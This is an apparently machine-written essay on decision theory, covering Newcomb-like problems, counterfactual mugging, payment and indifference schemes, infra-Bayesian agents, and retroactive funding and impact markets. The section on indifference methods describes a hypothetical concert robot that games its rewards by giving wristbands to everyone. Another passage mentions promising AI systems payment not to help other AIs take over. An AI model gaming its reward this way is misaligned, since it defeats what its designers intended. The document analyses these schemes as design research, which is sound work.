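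In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 with probability *p*, the learner's own probability of one-boxing, and two-boxing adds 5. As in the original problem, two-boxing pays more at every value of *p*, so the only ratifiable policy is always to two-box. That policy earns 5, while always one-boxing would earn 10. A learner that explored too little might settle on one-boxing, but only because it had not learned that two-boxing pays more under its current policy.

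In other problems, the best policy is ratifiable but some learners can't reach it. In Death in Damascus, a person chooses between Damascus and Aleppo and survives by avoiding the city where Death is waiting. Death predicts the person's policy and picks a city with the same probabilities. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner takes the act that looks best, except for rare random exploration. It never mixes evenly, so if it keeps exploring, it can never settle on a policy. A learner that gradually shifts probability towards better acts can do well on such problems. In experiments on a variant where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, it reliably found this policy as long as it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

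Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three acts in which even gradual learners fail. The only ratifiable policy gives each act equal probability, but whenever a learner gets close to that policy, the rewards push the learner away. They suspect the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent uses the learner's own probabilities and a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. In their simulations, the learners kept cycling between the three moves, but Bell and colleagues could not prove that the cycling continues forever.

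Learners that assign values to whole policies avoid some of these failures. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners end up with the best of the policies they consider, as an updateless agent would by policy search. By contrast, a value-based learner that played counterfactual mugging repeatedly would record a $100 loss each time it paid after tails and no loss each time it refused. Any prize after heads would arrive in a round where it had made no choice. It would therefore learn to refuse, and so get nothing from Omega, unless someone added a payment for handing over the money.

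## Designing rewards that are fixed before the choice

Cooper and colleagues change a CDT agent's beliefs about where it is. A designer can instead add a transfer that is announced before the agent chooses. The condition below and the three payment rules tested against it are derived here from the definitions already given and are not published results.

### How large a transfer must be

Let *a*\* be the act that the best policy prescribes for the agent's observation, and let *a* be any other act open to it. V(*a*) is the payoff that the agent expects from *a* after updating, according to its own decision theory. T(*a*) is the transfer it expects if it does *a*. The agent does *a*\* if, for every alternative *a*,

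T(*a*\*) − T(*a*) > V(*a*) − V(*a*\*).

The right-hand side is what the agent expects to lose by following the plan. After tails in counterfactual mugging, this loss is $100. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent expects to lose $1,000 by taking one box, while an EDT agent expects to gain and needs no transfer. So the transfer required depends on both the problem and the agent's decision theory.

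Only the difference between the transfer for paying Omega and the transfer for refusing affects the choice, so a $101 reward for paying works as well as a $101 fine for refusing. However, someone has to provide the reward every time it works, while a fine that persuades the agent to pay Omega is never collected. If the agent thinks it has only a 50% chance of being fined for refusing, the fine must be above $200.

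The loss can also depend on what other people expect. When Alice holds a low card, hiding it costs her 25 cents if Bob expects her to hide every card. A 30-cent fine for showing a card would then keep her to her plan. But if Bob expects her to show low cards, hiding one costs her a dollar, so she would show it and pay the fine, as Bob expected. With a fine above a dollar, she hides the card whatever he expects.

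### A deposit

Suppose that before the toss the agent gives $150 to a custodian, who will keep it if Omega asks for $100 and the agent refuses. Otherwise the custodian returns it. After tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $150, so an agent following CDT or EDT pays. It therefore always gets the deposit back, and its policy keeps the full prior value of $4,950. Any deposit above $100 would work. Nesov's contract with a $1,000 penalty works the same way.

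Omega's forecast has to take the deposit into account. If Omega made its forecast earlier, or never finds out about the deposit, it may expect the agent to refuse. The agent then pays after tails and wins nothing after heads, so the deposit costs it $50 on average. If Omega takes the deposit into account with probability *s*, and otherwise expects a refusal, making the deposit is worth 5,000*s* − 50 dollars on average, which is positive when *s* is above 1%. An agent that has already seen tails has no reason to make a deposit, because it would only commit the agent to losing $100.

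The custodian must also refuse to bargain. After tails, the agent could offer the custodian $50 to return the deposit even though the agent hasn't paid Omega. The agent would lose $50 instead of $100, and the custodian would gain $50 instead of nothing. If Omega foresees this bargain, it will predict that the agent won't pay, and the agent will get nothing after heads. The agent therefore does better with a custodian that can't renegotiate, such as a program that neither side can alter.

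A deposit commits an agent to a bad plan as firmly as to a good one. If Omega's prize were only $50, paying would have a prior value of −$25, but an agent with a $150 deposit at stake would still pay. So someone has to work out beforehand that paying is the better policy.

### A bonus that rises with wealth

A sponsor might instead offer the agent a bonus of 10% of its final wealth. An agent that starts with $1,000 and sees tails ends with $900 and a $90 bonus if it pays, or $1,000 and a $100 bonus if it refuses. The bonus therefore adds $10 to the advantage of refusing. Any bonus that grows with final wealth has the same problem, because refusing always leaves the agent $100 richer after tails. A bonus on the $10,000 prize does not help either, because after tails the agent knows that it will not get the prize.

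This bonus is an *outcome payment*, a reward that depends only on how things turned out. An outcome payment that fell as wealth rose could lead the agent to pay Omega. For example, a sponsor could give the agent $101 whenever it ended up $100 poorer. But the agent would also earn the $101 if it dropped $100 down a drain. A deposit avoids this because it is tied to an *act payment*, which depends on what the agent did and what it knew at the time, whatever the result.

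### Payment for the prior value of a policy

A judge could also pay the agent *k* times the prior value of its policy, whichever way the coin lands. The agent would receive 4,950*k* for a policy of paying and nothing for a policy of refusing. If it cares only about this reward, it pays Omega for any positive *k*. If it also cares about its ordinary winnings and losses, paying is worth 4,950*k* − 100 after tails, so it pays when *k* is above 100/4,950, or about 0.02. At *k* = 0.03, the reward is $148.50 and the agent has a net gain of $48.50.

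The judge must use the prior even after seeing the coin. A judge who updated on tails would value paying at −$100 and score refusing higher. If the judge keeps to the prior, the reward multiplies every policy's prior value by 1 + *k*, so the ranking of policies in advance stays the same. Unlike a deposit, this reward would also deter the agent from paying when the prize is only $50.

In general, *k* must be larger than the agent's loss after updating divided by the prior value it gains by following the plan. This threshold varies widely between problems.

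| Problem and observation | Loss after updating | Gain in prior value | *k* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, both full | $1,000 | $979,010 | 0.001 |
| Counterfactual mugging, tails | $100 | $4,950 | 0.02 |
| Alice's card game, low card (Bob expects her to hide it) | 25¢ | 25¢ | 1 |
| Bomb in the left-hand box (death costs $1 billion) | About $1 billion | About $100 | About 10 million |

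A transfer works only if the agent values it and someone can deliver it. In Bomb, a judge would have to offer about a billion dollars to get the agent to carry out a plan that, judged in advance, is worth $100, and the agent would die before it could spend the money. The agent is also the last person in the universe, so nobody else is left to pay or receive the reward.

### When it is better to pay for an act

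The agent makes only one choice in counterfactual mugging. If its policy covers several choices, rewarding it for prior value may leave it with a policy that is stable but inferior. In the earlier two-room example, the agent gets 5 for choosing A in both rooms, 10 for choosing B in both, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose A in the other room, switching to B in this one cuts the judge's reward from 5*k* to 0, so it keeps choosing A, and a higher *k* only increases the loss from switching.

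A fine of 6 for each choice of A prevents this. An agent that expects to choose A in the other room loses 5 by choosing B here but avoids the fine of 6. If it expects to choose B there, B is better here even without the fine. It therefore chooses B in both rooms, gets the 10 and pays no fines. The fine has to exceed the most the agent could expect to lose by choosing B, whatever it expects to choose in the other room.

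Rewarding prior value also gives some learning programs too little information to learn from. If the judge's reward depends only on the learner's current policy, every act gets the same reward while that policy is in force. A value-based learner of the kind Bell and colleagues study then has no basis for choosing one act more often than another.

However, paying for acts is less suitable when the best policy is random. At her best probability of continuing, 2/3, the absent-minded driver values continuing and turning off equally, so a bonus for either act would make her prefer that act. A reward of *k*(4*p* − 3*p*²) would be greatest at *p* = 2/3, so it would lead her to the right policy if she could choose a single *p* for the whole trip. But the judge would have to know *p*, and nobody can determine it from a single trip.

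### Contracts and self-modification

The two rules that get Omega paid need different kinds of help.

| | Deposit | Payment for prior value |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Someone identifies the right act once | A judge can value every policy |
| Funds | Over $100, which the agent gets back | Over $100, which the judge has to spend |
| Enforcement | A custodian who will not bargain | A judge who keeps the promise and the prior |
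| Timing | In place before Omega's forecast | Promised before Omega's forecast |

The bonus on final wealth is much easier to run because it only requires someone to count the money, but it cannot get the agent to pay Omega.

An agent that can't afford a deposit could promise part of its prize to a backer instead. The backer might agree to give the agent $101 after tails if the agent pays Omega, in return for $200 after heads. The backer expects to gain 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 101 = $49.50, and the agent's plan is still worth $4,900.50 in advance. The contract has to bind both of them, because the backer would like to keep the $101 after tails and the agent would like to keep the $200 after heads.

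An agent that can rewrite its own program may not need a contract. Before Omega makes its forecast, the agent can replace the rule that makes it refuse to pay with one that makes it pay. This requires no funds or custodian, and if the change is permanent, the agent can't renegotiate it later. Omega still has to examine the new program, or at least foresee the change.

CDT and EDT both recommend such changes. Oesterheld (2019) points out in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that someone convinced by either theory might therefore want an AI to follow a different one. The designer could build in the better theory or leave the AI to modify itself. Building it in helps when the AI could otherwise change itself only after a predictor had examined it.

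A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests a general rule that an algorithm should do whatever its creator would have wanted. With enough time and computing power, the creator could have written down the best output for every possible input, and the algorithm would return the entry for its present input. In counterfactual mugging that entry is "give $100", because paying maximized the creator's expected utility when the creator wrote the program. The entry also depends on timing. If the creator wrote the program after learning that the coin had landed tails, and wanted only to maximize expected utility from then on, the entry would be "refuse".

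None of these devices can bind an agent that first hears of the game after the coin lands tails. Someone could still reward the agent for having paid, but a reward that nobody promised raises different questions.

### Whose decision theory governs a reward

The results for final wealth and prior value are related to a more general result about who decides what a reward encourages. Oesterheld studies *approval-directed* agents, which choose the act they expect an overseer to score highest. He intends them to model reinforcement learning, with the overseer representing the reward function.

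Such a system contains two decision theories. The agent uses one to predict the score for each act, and the overseer uses the other to estimate how much utility the act achieves. If the two theories differ, it isn't obvious which will determine what the agent does.

Oesterheld compares two versions of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 90% of the time. In the first, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent received. In the second, someone secretly invests the money in things the overseer values, and she sees only which boxes the agent took.

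| What the overseer uses | A CDT agent takes | An EDT agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| The money she sees | Both boxes | One box |
| The act alone, scored by CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The act alone, scored by EDT | One box | One box |

When the overseer can see the money, her decision theory makes no difference, because she only scores the result. The agent then chooses as it would in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

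When she sees only the act, she has to estimate the result. If she uses EDT, she scores one-boxing at 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 and two-boxing at 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. These scores depend on the act and not on what is in the box, so taking one box causes a higher score, and even a CDT agent takes one box. If she uses CDT, she scores two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing, so even an EDT agent takes both boxes.

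The proof relies on the fact that you can't expect new evidence to move your estimate in a particular direction. The overseer may know more than the agent, but the agent's average forecast of her estimate still equals its own estimate on the evidence it has. When the overseer observes enough of the world, her observations determine her estimate, and knowing the act doesn't change it. The agent therefore maximizes utility according to its own decision theory. If she scores only the act, the agent instead maximizes the formula she uses to score it.

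An overseer who believes in CDT agrees that the best estimate of the agent's winnings is $101,000 after it takes both boxes and $900,000 after it takes one. But if she scores acts by these estimates, the agent will learn to one-box, which she considers a mistake. To make it take both boxes, she has to use scores that she knows are inaccurate estimates of its winnings.

The same division explains the two results for counterfactual mugging. Whether the agent pays depends on its own judgement after tails if the reward is a bonus on wealth, and on the judge's if the reward is a payment for prior value. But Oesterheld's theorem does not show that an overseer can produce every updateless choice. His overseer knows everything the agent knows, including that the coin landed tails, so she would score paying at −$100 under either CDT or EDT. To get the agent to pay Omega, she would also have to ignore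 how the coin landed when calculating the score. Oesterheld sets aside the question of whether agents should choose policies in advance.

Oesterheld advises that if designers want the overseer's decision theory to govern the agent's choices, she should assign rewards before she observes anything new about the world. This makes her rewards less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If she bases rewards on both the agent's act and later observations, the designers need to give her and the agent compatible decision theories. These results apply to a single decision by an agent that already has a model of its world. Oesterheld leaves sequences of decisions for later work.

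### Compensation that makes an agent indifferent

Armstrong has worked since 2010 on *indifference* methods, which change an agent's rewards so that it stops caring about some feature of its situation. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes five of them, using the example of a robot at a concert. At the entrance, the robot is supposed to give wristbands to people it judges to be at least 18. Later it works at the bar, where it may serve only people with wristbands. It gets one reward for judging ages correctly without asking for ID, and another for serving drinks to the right people. With only the first reward, it gives wristbands to people who look old enough, but with both, it gives one to everybody so that it can serve more drinks later.

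In one solution, the robot works for the first reward until it moves to the bar and then switches to the second. At the switch it also receives a compensatory reward, which *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* defines as

(what it could still have earned under the old reward) − (what it now expects to earn under the new one).

Suppose the agent could have earned nothing more under the old reward. At the bar, to use invented numbers, it expects to earn 10 if everyone has a wristband and 6 if only adults do. The compensation is −10 in the first case and −6 in the second, so its expected total after the switch is zero in both, and it gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands. Once the compensation is fixed, it still earns more by serving drinks properly, so it does its job.

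In counterfactual mugging, exact compensation would refund the $100 whenever the agent paid Omega. The agent would then be indifferent between paying and refusing, so a designer would have to add at least a little more to meet the transfer condition. Similarly, the robot has no incentive to preserve the compensation in its case, because it expects neither to gain nor to lose by deleting it. A small surplus would make the arrangement more stable.

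Other methods make a reward depend on an event that the agent can't influence. For example, the robot's reward for serving a drink can depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. Giving wristbands to teenagers doesn't affect this, so the robot no longer has a reason to do it. This method requires a suitable default policy. In this example, the default is to check everyone, which would annoy customers if the robot actually did it.

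A further method, *effective disbelief*, gives the agent the same reward whatever it has done if some event outside its control occurs. The agent then behaves as if the event were impossible, because nothing it does can affect its reward in that case. If a designer fixed the reward after tails in this way, an agent choosing a policy before the toss would consider only its reward after heads and plan to pay Omega. After tails, it would have no reason either to abandon the plan or to keep to it.

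But this agent would also agree to pay $20,000 after tails for the same $10,000 prize, a policy with a prior value of −$5,000. It ignores the cost of the plan, whereas an updateless agent weighs that cost against the prize. Indifference methods can remove an unwanted incentive without anyone needing to understand all of a complicated reward, but they do not identify the best policy. Their calculations also have to use the agent's own probabilities, even mistaken ones, because the agent will respond to the rewards it expects.

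### A reward for proving the predictor wrong

Infra-Bayesian agents plan for the worst of a set of possible environments. They respond to a different kind of reward, one they never expect to collect. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa call the force that picks the worst environment "Murphy".

Their *Nirvana trick* represents a predictor by a set of environments, one for each policy it might have predicted. If the agent ever contradicts the prediction, it enters "Nirvana" and receives a very large or infinite reward. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he chooses an environment in which the prediction is correct. In counterfactual mugging, the calculation has two cases for each policy.

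| Agent's policy | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,950 | Infinite | $4,950 |
| Refuse | Infinite | $0 | $0 |

An agent whose policy contradicts Omega's prediction has a one-half chance of seeing tails and reaching Nirvana, so its expected reward is infinite. Without the Nirvana trick, the agent would refuse to pay, because the worst case for refusing is $0, while the worst case for paying is an expected loss of $50, which occurs if Omega predicted refusal.

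On Newcomb's problem, the infra-Bayesian agent acts like an EDT agent that is certain the predictor is right. But according to a comment on *Infra-Bayesianism distillation*, the two act differently in counterfactual mugging, where the infra-Bayesian agent pays even after seeing tails.

Like the forfeit of a deposit, Nirvana influences the choice without ever occurring. It needs no funds or custodian because it exists only in the agent's model of the problem, but the builder must put a correct description of the predictor into that model. *Belief functions and decision theory* proves that the method chooses exactly as UDT does when there is a single environment that depends on the agent's policy. When there is a set of such environments, the method chooses the policy whose worst case is best. The post calls its analysis of the standard problems "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that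 the agent starts with the right description. It would be more useful to know whether an agent could learn such a description by facing the problem repeatedly.

Murphy prefers a correct prediction only if the agent gains more from Nirvana than it loses by being misjudged. Suppose Nirvana after tails is worth a finite *N* dollars in total. If Omega wrongly predicts refusal, the agent gets nothing after heads, so a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × *N*. This is more than the $4,950 from a correct prediction only if *N* is above $9,900. With a smaller positive *N*, the agent would still choose to pay, but it would undervalue its policy.

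An infinite reward always meets this condition. Diffractor and Vanessa also consider a reward of 1 in every later period, which makes the mathematics neater but covers fewer problems. This finite reward may be too small if the agent could disprove the prediction only in a very unlikely situation or far in the future.

The infinite reward also causes trouble if the agent can randomize freely. An agent that tossed its own coin would have some chance of contradicting any definite prediction, and even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is worth more than any finite payoff. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore restrict the agent to definite policies. To act at random, it has to use a randomizing device in its environment, which may be biased or open to inspection by others. The version in *Belief functions and decision theory* also assumes that the agent remembers its history, so it does not cover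 the absent-minded driver.

One can object that an infinite reward that no one will ever pay is an artificial way to get the desired answer. A later comment on Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction says that the trick began as a "weird hack that happens to work" but now follows naturally from a more elegant form of the mathematics. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses a version without the infinite reward. It treats an act that contradicts the prediction as a logical contradiction, and the branch containing that act adds nothing to the agent's expected loss. Murphy tries to maximize that loss, so he again has reason to choose a correct prediction. The agent still pays in counterfactual mugging.

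This version fails on the transparent boxes if the predictor is perfect and fills the second box only for an agent that would leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent would leave it, but Murphy chooses an environment with the opposite prediction. The second box is then empty, so the agent never gets to prove the prediction wrong, and Murphy is not penalized for the error. The agent expects an empty box whatever its policy, so it has no reason to prefer a policy of one-boxing when both boxes are full.

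The failure depends on the false prediction staying hidden. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* rules out such cases with a condition called *pseudocausality*. Roughly, any worse policy must differ from the best one in at least one situation that can arise under the worse policy. The transparent problem fails this condition because an agent that would take both full boxes never sees them. Counterfactual mugging meets it because an agent that would refuse still sees tails half the time.

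A small amount of error in the predictor can make one-boxing the better policy in the transparent problem, provided that the agent plays often enough. Suppose that the predictor fills the box 1% of the time even for an agent that would take both. In a single round, the agent still has no reason to prefer one-boxing. But if the predictor wrongly judges a one-boxer, the chance that the agent sees only empty boxes falls to about 37% after 100 rounds and to less than 1% after 500, so Murphy can no longer rely on the false prediction staying hidden.

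The version with an infinite reward works even against a perfect predictor. *Belief functions and decision theory* has the agent assign an arbitrarily small but nonzero probability to an otherwise impossible contradiction. Multiplying that probability by an infinite reward is enough to make Murphy avoid the false prediction.

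## Rewarding past actions after the outcome is known

Deposits and payments for prior value work only if someone sets them up before the agent chooses, and often nobody does. When a person does something useful without any promise of payment, the people who benefited must decide afterward whether to pay. If they do, they must also choose whether to base the payment on the act's expected value beforehand or on its actual outcome.

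### When an unpromised reward is worth paying

Let B be the benefit of an act to the person who might later pay for it, and let R be the reward. The actor does the act with probability *p*₀ if the payer's policy is never to reward such acts, and with probability *p*₁ if the payer's policy is to reward them. A policy of never rewarding has a prior value of *p*₀B. A policy of rewarding has a prior value of *p*₁(B − R), so it is better when

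(*p*₁ − *p*₀)B > *p*₁R.

The left side is the value of the extra acts that the policy brings about. The right side is the expected cost, which includes rewards to people who would have acted anyway.

Suppose the benefit is $1,000, the reward is $100 and *p*₀ is 0.30. If *p*₁ is 0.35, the extra acts are worth $50 and the rewards cost $35, so the payer gains $15. If *p*₁ is 0.31, the extra acts are worth $10 and the rewards cost $31, so the payer loses $21. The payer breaks even when *p*₁ is one third.

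A payer that follows CDT or EDT will refuse in both cases, because it knows the act has already happened. An updateless payer accepts the known loss for the sake of the policy, as it does when Omega asks for money after the coin lands tails.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a policy of paying raises the chance of rescue from 0.01 to 0.99, because the driver can predict whether her passenger will pay. Most people who do something useful can't make such a prediction about whoever might reward them, and they may even have died before the payer was born.

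An actor's hope of a reward gives the payer a reason to pay only if that hope depended on the payer's policy. As a simple model, suppose the act's cost to the actor is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1,000, and the actor would bear a cost of up to $300 without any reward. An actor who gives the $100 reward a 50% chance will bear up to $350, and so acts with probability 0.35. If the actor would have given it a 50% chance whatever the payer's policy was, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are both 0.35, and a policy of rewarding loses $35 on average. If the actor would have expected nothing from a payer who never rewards, *p*₀ is 0.30 and the policy gains $15 on average.

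The same model shows how large the reward should be, assuming that actors expect nothing from a payer who never rewards.

| Chance actors give to a reward from a payer who does reward | Best reward | Prior value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $350 | $422.50 |
| 50% | $200 | $320 |
| 30% or less | None | $300 |

When actors are too doubtful, a larger reward doesn't help, because most of the money goes to people who would have acted without it.

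Many rewards for past acts have a simpler justification. An employer who pays a bonus for finished work encourages the staff to work well next year, and under CDT that is enough reason to pay it. The formula matters most when there are no later acts to encourage.

### Whether a future civilization would reward its helpers

Thomas Kwa asked in an online post how to plan for retirement if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task, might end existing property rights. The commenter habryka answered that if things go well, he expects many people to want to reward those who helped, and expects to spend a good deal of his own resources doing so. He also thinks people needn't worry much about leaving records, because a far more intelligent humanity will be able to work out who did what.

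Kwa was pessimistic because large material rewards for past contributions have been rare, and because most people don't accept a decision theory in which a later reward gives anyone an incentive for a one-off act. He added that the incentive works only if both sides believe in it, the way they believe in property rights.

He supported the historical point with a list written by the AI model Claude. Claude noted that scientists such as Darwin and Curie got statues and prizes named after them, that reparations go to victims, not benefactors, and that veterans' benefits are usually contractual. Another commenter pointed to the long tradition of giving victorious commanders wealth and titles. Claude's list is a quick selection of examples, not a survey, and it concerns societies far poorer than the one habryka has in mind, as Claude acknowledged.

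habryka replied that people reward finished work all the time. They give prizes, and most would think badly of an employer who refused to recognize good work because it was a one-off. He also thinks most people feel they shouldn't betray a partner in the last round of a game. Kwa answered that employers have reputations to protect and that prizes often aim to shape what a field does next. In his view, people keep faith in the last round because it is useful to be trustworthy, and this habit won't extend to everything that a rough guess at decision theory might recommend. Another participant knew of no workplace that rewards people for good work after they have left. In most of habryka's examples the payer has something to gain later, so they don't show that people will pay when the updateless reason is the only one left.

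Much of the exchange was about whether a wiser civilization would accept that reason. habryka expects much smarter people to reject any theory that rules out retroactive incentives, just as he expects them to accept evolution. A critic objected that intelligence is not the same as philosophical competence, and that nobody can yet formalize FDT or UDT well enough to calculate what they recommend in dealings between a human and a superintelligence. The critic added that even if CDT is wrong, such rewards might give people today practically no incentive under the right theory. habryka thought this possible but unlikely. He estimated that if humanity comes through the transition well, there is about a 70% chance that future civilizations will spend a decent amount of resources on aligning incentives retroactively.

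The critic's point is about the size of *p*₁ − *p*₀, and rejecting CDT does not settle it. People today cannot examine a future civilization the way the driver examines her passenger. They can only reason about what it would probably do, and their conclusions may depend more on their own temperament than on what its members will decide.

However, the effect might not have to be large. Kwa said he would feel better if an AI lab or a government had ever mentioned rewarding people with one hundred-millionth of all the resources humanity could reach for each "microdoom" averted. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of doom, so the rewards could total 1% of those resources. If value is proportional to resources, the policy would break even if it raised the chance of a good future from 50% to just over 50.5%. Neither side offered a measurement of how much the hope of a reward changes what people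 do.

Kwa offered a bet in which he would sell habryka shares in his future prizes if habryka thought they would come to at least 1% of Kwa's impact. He worried, though, that people value money now too highly for such a trade to happen. A market price for these shares would show how much people expect the future to pay, but not whether they would expect less if it were going to pay nothing.

Evan Hubinger applies this condition to how humanity should divide its resources after a transition to superintelligence that goes well. He says that the division can influence people now only if they are thinking about it now. Dividing resources according to who controls them today, including who controls AI systems, would encourage people to seize control instead of working on safety. Rewarding people for the good they turn out to have done would create much better incentives, but those who did the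 most good might not use their share well. He favours combining such rewards with spending resources wherever they do the most good. One reader suggested that the two goals are compatible, because someone who wants the most good overall may have to set aside a share for rewards. On that view, the inequality above indicates when setting aside a share is worthwhile.

### Whether a promise would help

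People alive now could try to remove the doubt by promising that their future selves will pay. In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, Dai argues that nothing anyone does today would bind people after such a transition. He compares the supposed commitment to yelling at another agent to do something it doesn't want to do. David Matolcsi, who had proposed such a commitment, agreed that it could not be binding. But he thinks that if a child solemnly promised to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on action figures once he became a rich adult, he would usually keep the promise.

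Dai doubts that the comparison holds. A rich adult hardly notices losing a hundred-millionth of his money, partly because each extra dollar benefits him less. Future people who spend resources directly on what they ultimately value may not have such diminishing returns, so losing the same fraction would matter more to them.

Anthony DiGiovanni then asked why Dai would expect his future self to follow UDT when doing so was against its interests. Dai answered that if his future self follows something like UDT, it will be because that self thinks doing so is right, not because of an earlier commitment. He added that he no longer fully endorses UDT, although he still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows.

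If Dai is right, a promise to pay in the distant future gives an actor little more security than no promise, since payment depends either way on what the payer will later think is right. The promise could still matter to a payer who cares about keeping their word, like the adult in Matolcsi's example.

Some people propose promising AI systems large payments for cooperating with humans when they could have helped other AI systems take over. Humans would check the AI systems' conduct later, when it should be much easier to verify. In a comment on Redwood Research's blog, a reader argues that breaking promises to early AI systems would be evidence that other civilizations in a similar position break theirs too. This gives a follower of EDT a possible reason to pay even after the AI systems have cooperated.

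### Paying for the act or for the result

Suppose a project costs the actor $10 and has a 10% chance of producing a $200 benefit and a 90% chance of producing nothing. The expected benefit is $20, so the project is worth doing. A payer can cover the actor's cost with an act payment of $10, or with an outcome payment of $100 on success, which has an expected value of 0.10 × $100 = $10. A larger payment of either kind gives the actor a positive reason to go ahead.

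If the actor cares only about expected money, the two payment policies have the same prior value. The payer expects to gain $20 − $10 = $10 by paying for the act and 0.10 × ($200 − $100) = $10 by paying for success. So although UDT evaluates policies in advance, it does not always favour paying for acts before their results are known.

If the project also has a 10% chance of doing $300 of harm to other people, its expected benefit falls to 0.10 × 200 − 0.10 × 300 = −$10, and after the $10 cost it loses $20 on average. A $150 prize for success still attracts the actor, whose expected profit is 0.10 × 150 − 10 = $5.

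| How the actor is paid | Expected profit without the risk of harm | Expected profit with the risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The expected benefit, or nothing if it is negative | $10 | −$10 |
| $150 on success | $5 | $5 |
| $150 on success, with a $40 fine for harm | $5 | $1 |
| $200 on success, with a $300 fine for harm | $10 | −$20 |

The $150 prize attracts people to both projects equally because it pays the same after a harmful result as after a harmless failure. In the last row, the actor receives the full benefit and pays for the full harm. This gives the right incentive, and the payer needs to know only the outcome, not any probabilities. The problem with the $150 prize is therefore that the actor's reward never falls below zero.

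Fines can't always solve this. With a $150 prize, the fine must be more than $50 to deter the harmful project, so it won't deter someone who has only $40 to lose. Fines also fail if the harm kills everyone, because nobody is left to collect them.

An updateless payer may therefore refuse to reward a success that it is glad happened. Suppose the $150 prize attracts a person who would otherwise have done nothing. The harmful project then costs other people $10 on average, and the prize costs another $15, so the policy has a prior value of −$25. The payer should refuse even when the project succeeds and produces $200. If the payer's policy is instead to pay $10 for the harmless project, it should pay even when that project fails. Both conclusions assume, as before, that the actor's expectations tracked the payer's policy.

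### Retroactive funding and impact markets

*Retroactive funding* means paying for publicly beneficial work once its results are known. An *impact market* adds investors. People who start a project sell certificates for shares in the credit for its impact, and investors buy them early in the hope that a funder will later pay more for them. The founders of one such market compare this to investors backing a small company that a large one may later buy. The funder usually announces beforehand that it will pay for good work, so the reward is partly promised, but the funder decides later which work was good and how much to pay.

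This arrangement can use knowledge that the funder lacks. Suppose a project costs $1 million, and the funder thinks it has a 10% chance of success while a well-informed investor thinks it has a 20% chance. Paying for such projects in advance would cost the funder $10 million per expected success, so it could offer $10 million for a finished success. The investor would then expect to get back $2 million for each $1 million spent. If the funder instead put the chance of success at 99% and the investor put it at 99.5%, the investor would, by the same calculation, expect to gain only about 0.5%. Impact markets are therefore most useful for risky projects that some people know much more about than the funder does.

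A funder learns more about a project's results by waiting, but investors want compensation for the delay. If an investor could earn 30% a year elsewhere, doubling the money is attractive only if it takes less than about 2.6 years. The founders illustrate this with a scientific paper. After two or three years it is fairly clear whether someone has written the paper, published it and found readers. Most of its impact may take ten years to become clear, and even then a respected paper can turn out to be wrong.

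Critics object that impact markets reward harmful gambles. If a project turns out very well, its certificates may be worth a lot, but if it is a disaster, they are worth nothing and the holders owe nothing. One critic pointed out that this applied to the founders' own work. Even if impact markets were 90% likely to prove extremely harmful, the founders could expect to make money by selling certificates for having helped create the markets.

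The founders said they had spent about nine months thinking about such risks. They proposed a measure called Attributed Impact, which is meant to account for what a project could have been expected to do, so that a lucky result would not make a reckless project valuable. They hoped early funders would establish the measure and later buyers would follow it. The critic asked whether later funders would understand such a complicated definition or care about it. This is a serious difficulty, because an investor who expects even one rich buyer to ignore the measure has a reason to back a reckless project. The founders could choose which funders to recruit, but they acknowledged that anyone could pay for past work without using their market.

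Funders who want to pay by value expected in advance also have to get the amount right. The harmless $10 project had an expected benefit of $20, but a funder who pays only for successes can't cap the payment at $20. A 10% chance of winning $20 is worth only $2, so nobody would spend $10 for it. The funder has to either pay for failures as well or offer more than $100 for a success. The funder should pay nothing for the project that may do harm, even after it succeeds.

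In another exchange, a critic argued that an impact market affects only projects that ordinary funders would have turned down, which are unusually likely to be harmful. A defender replied that most people start such projects for good reasons, and that ordinary grants already encourage people to aim for huge successes and ignore the risks. The defender added that selling shares at least produces a numerical assessment from outsiders. The critic answered that feedback can do more harm than good if it counts a terrible outcome as neutral. The strength of the critic's first argument depends on why the ordinary funders declined. If they saw a danger that investors ignore, the market makes things worse, but if they lacked time to investigate a small project, an investor who already knows the people involved may be correcting a mistake.

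Sellers can also choose what to reveal. Someone could start ten projects under different names, each with a 10% chance of success, and later offer only a successful one for sale. The chance of at least one success is about 65%, and a funder who sees only the successful project doesn't know about the other nine or any harm they did. The founders planned to read every submission to their first contest and were interested in buying certificates for exposing cheats.

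These safeguards have hardly been tested in impact markets. A comment on *retroactive funding for alignment* reports that the Impact Markets team, whose project is now called GiveWiki, spent about two years trying to start such a system but could not find retroactive funders after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

### Rewards that only survivors can pay

The same comment suggests making payments once humanity has survived another year or the arrival of AGI. Such payments would give people a stake in survival. But if the size of the payment depends on who gets credit, they could also encourage people to take risks with everyone's lives.

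A reader of Hubinger's proposal described a choice of this kind. If a person takes charge, there is a 10% chance that they save the world. If they stand aside, there is a 15% chance that someone else does. In either case, everyone dies if nobody succeeds. Standing aside is better for humanity, but suppose survivors give a saviour a reward worth *S* and everyone else a reward worth *s*. Then a selfish person takes charge if 0.10 × *S* is more than 0.15 × *s*, which means *S* is more than 1.5 times *s*.

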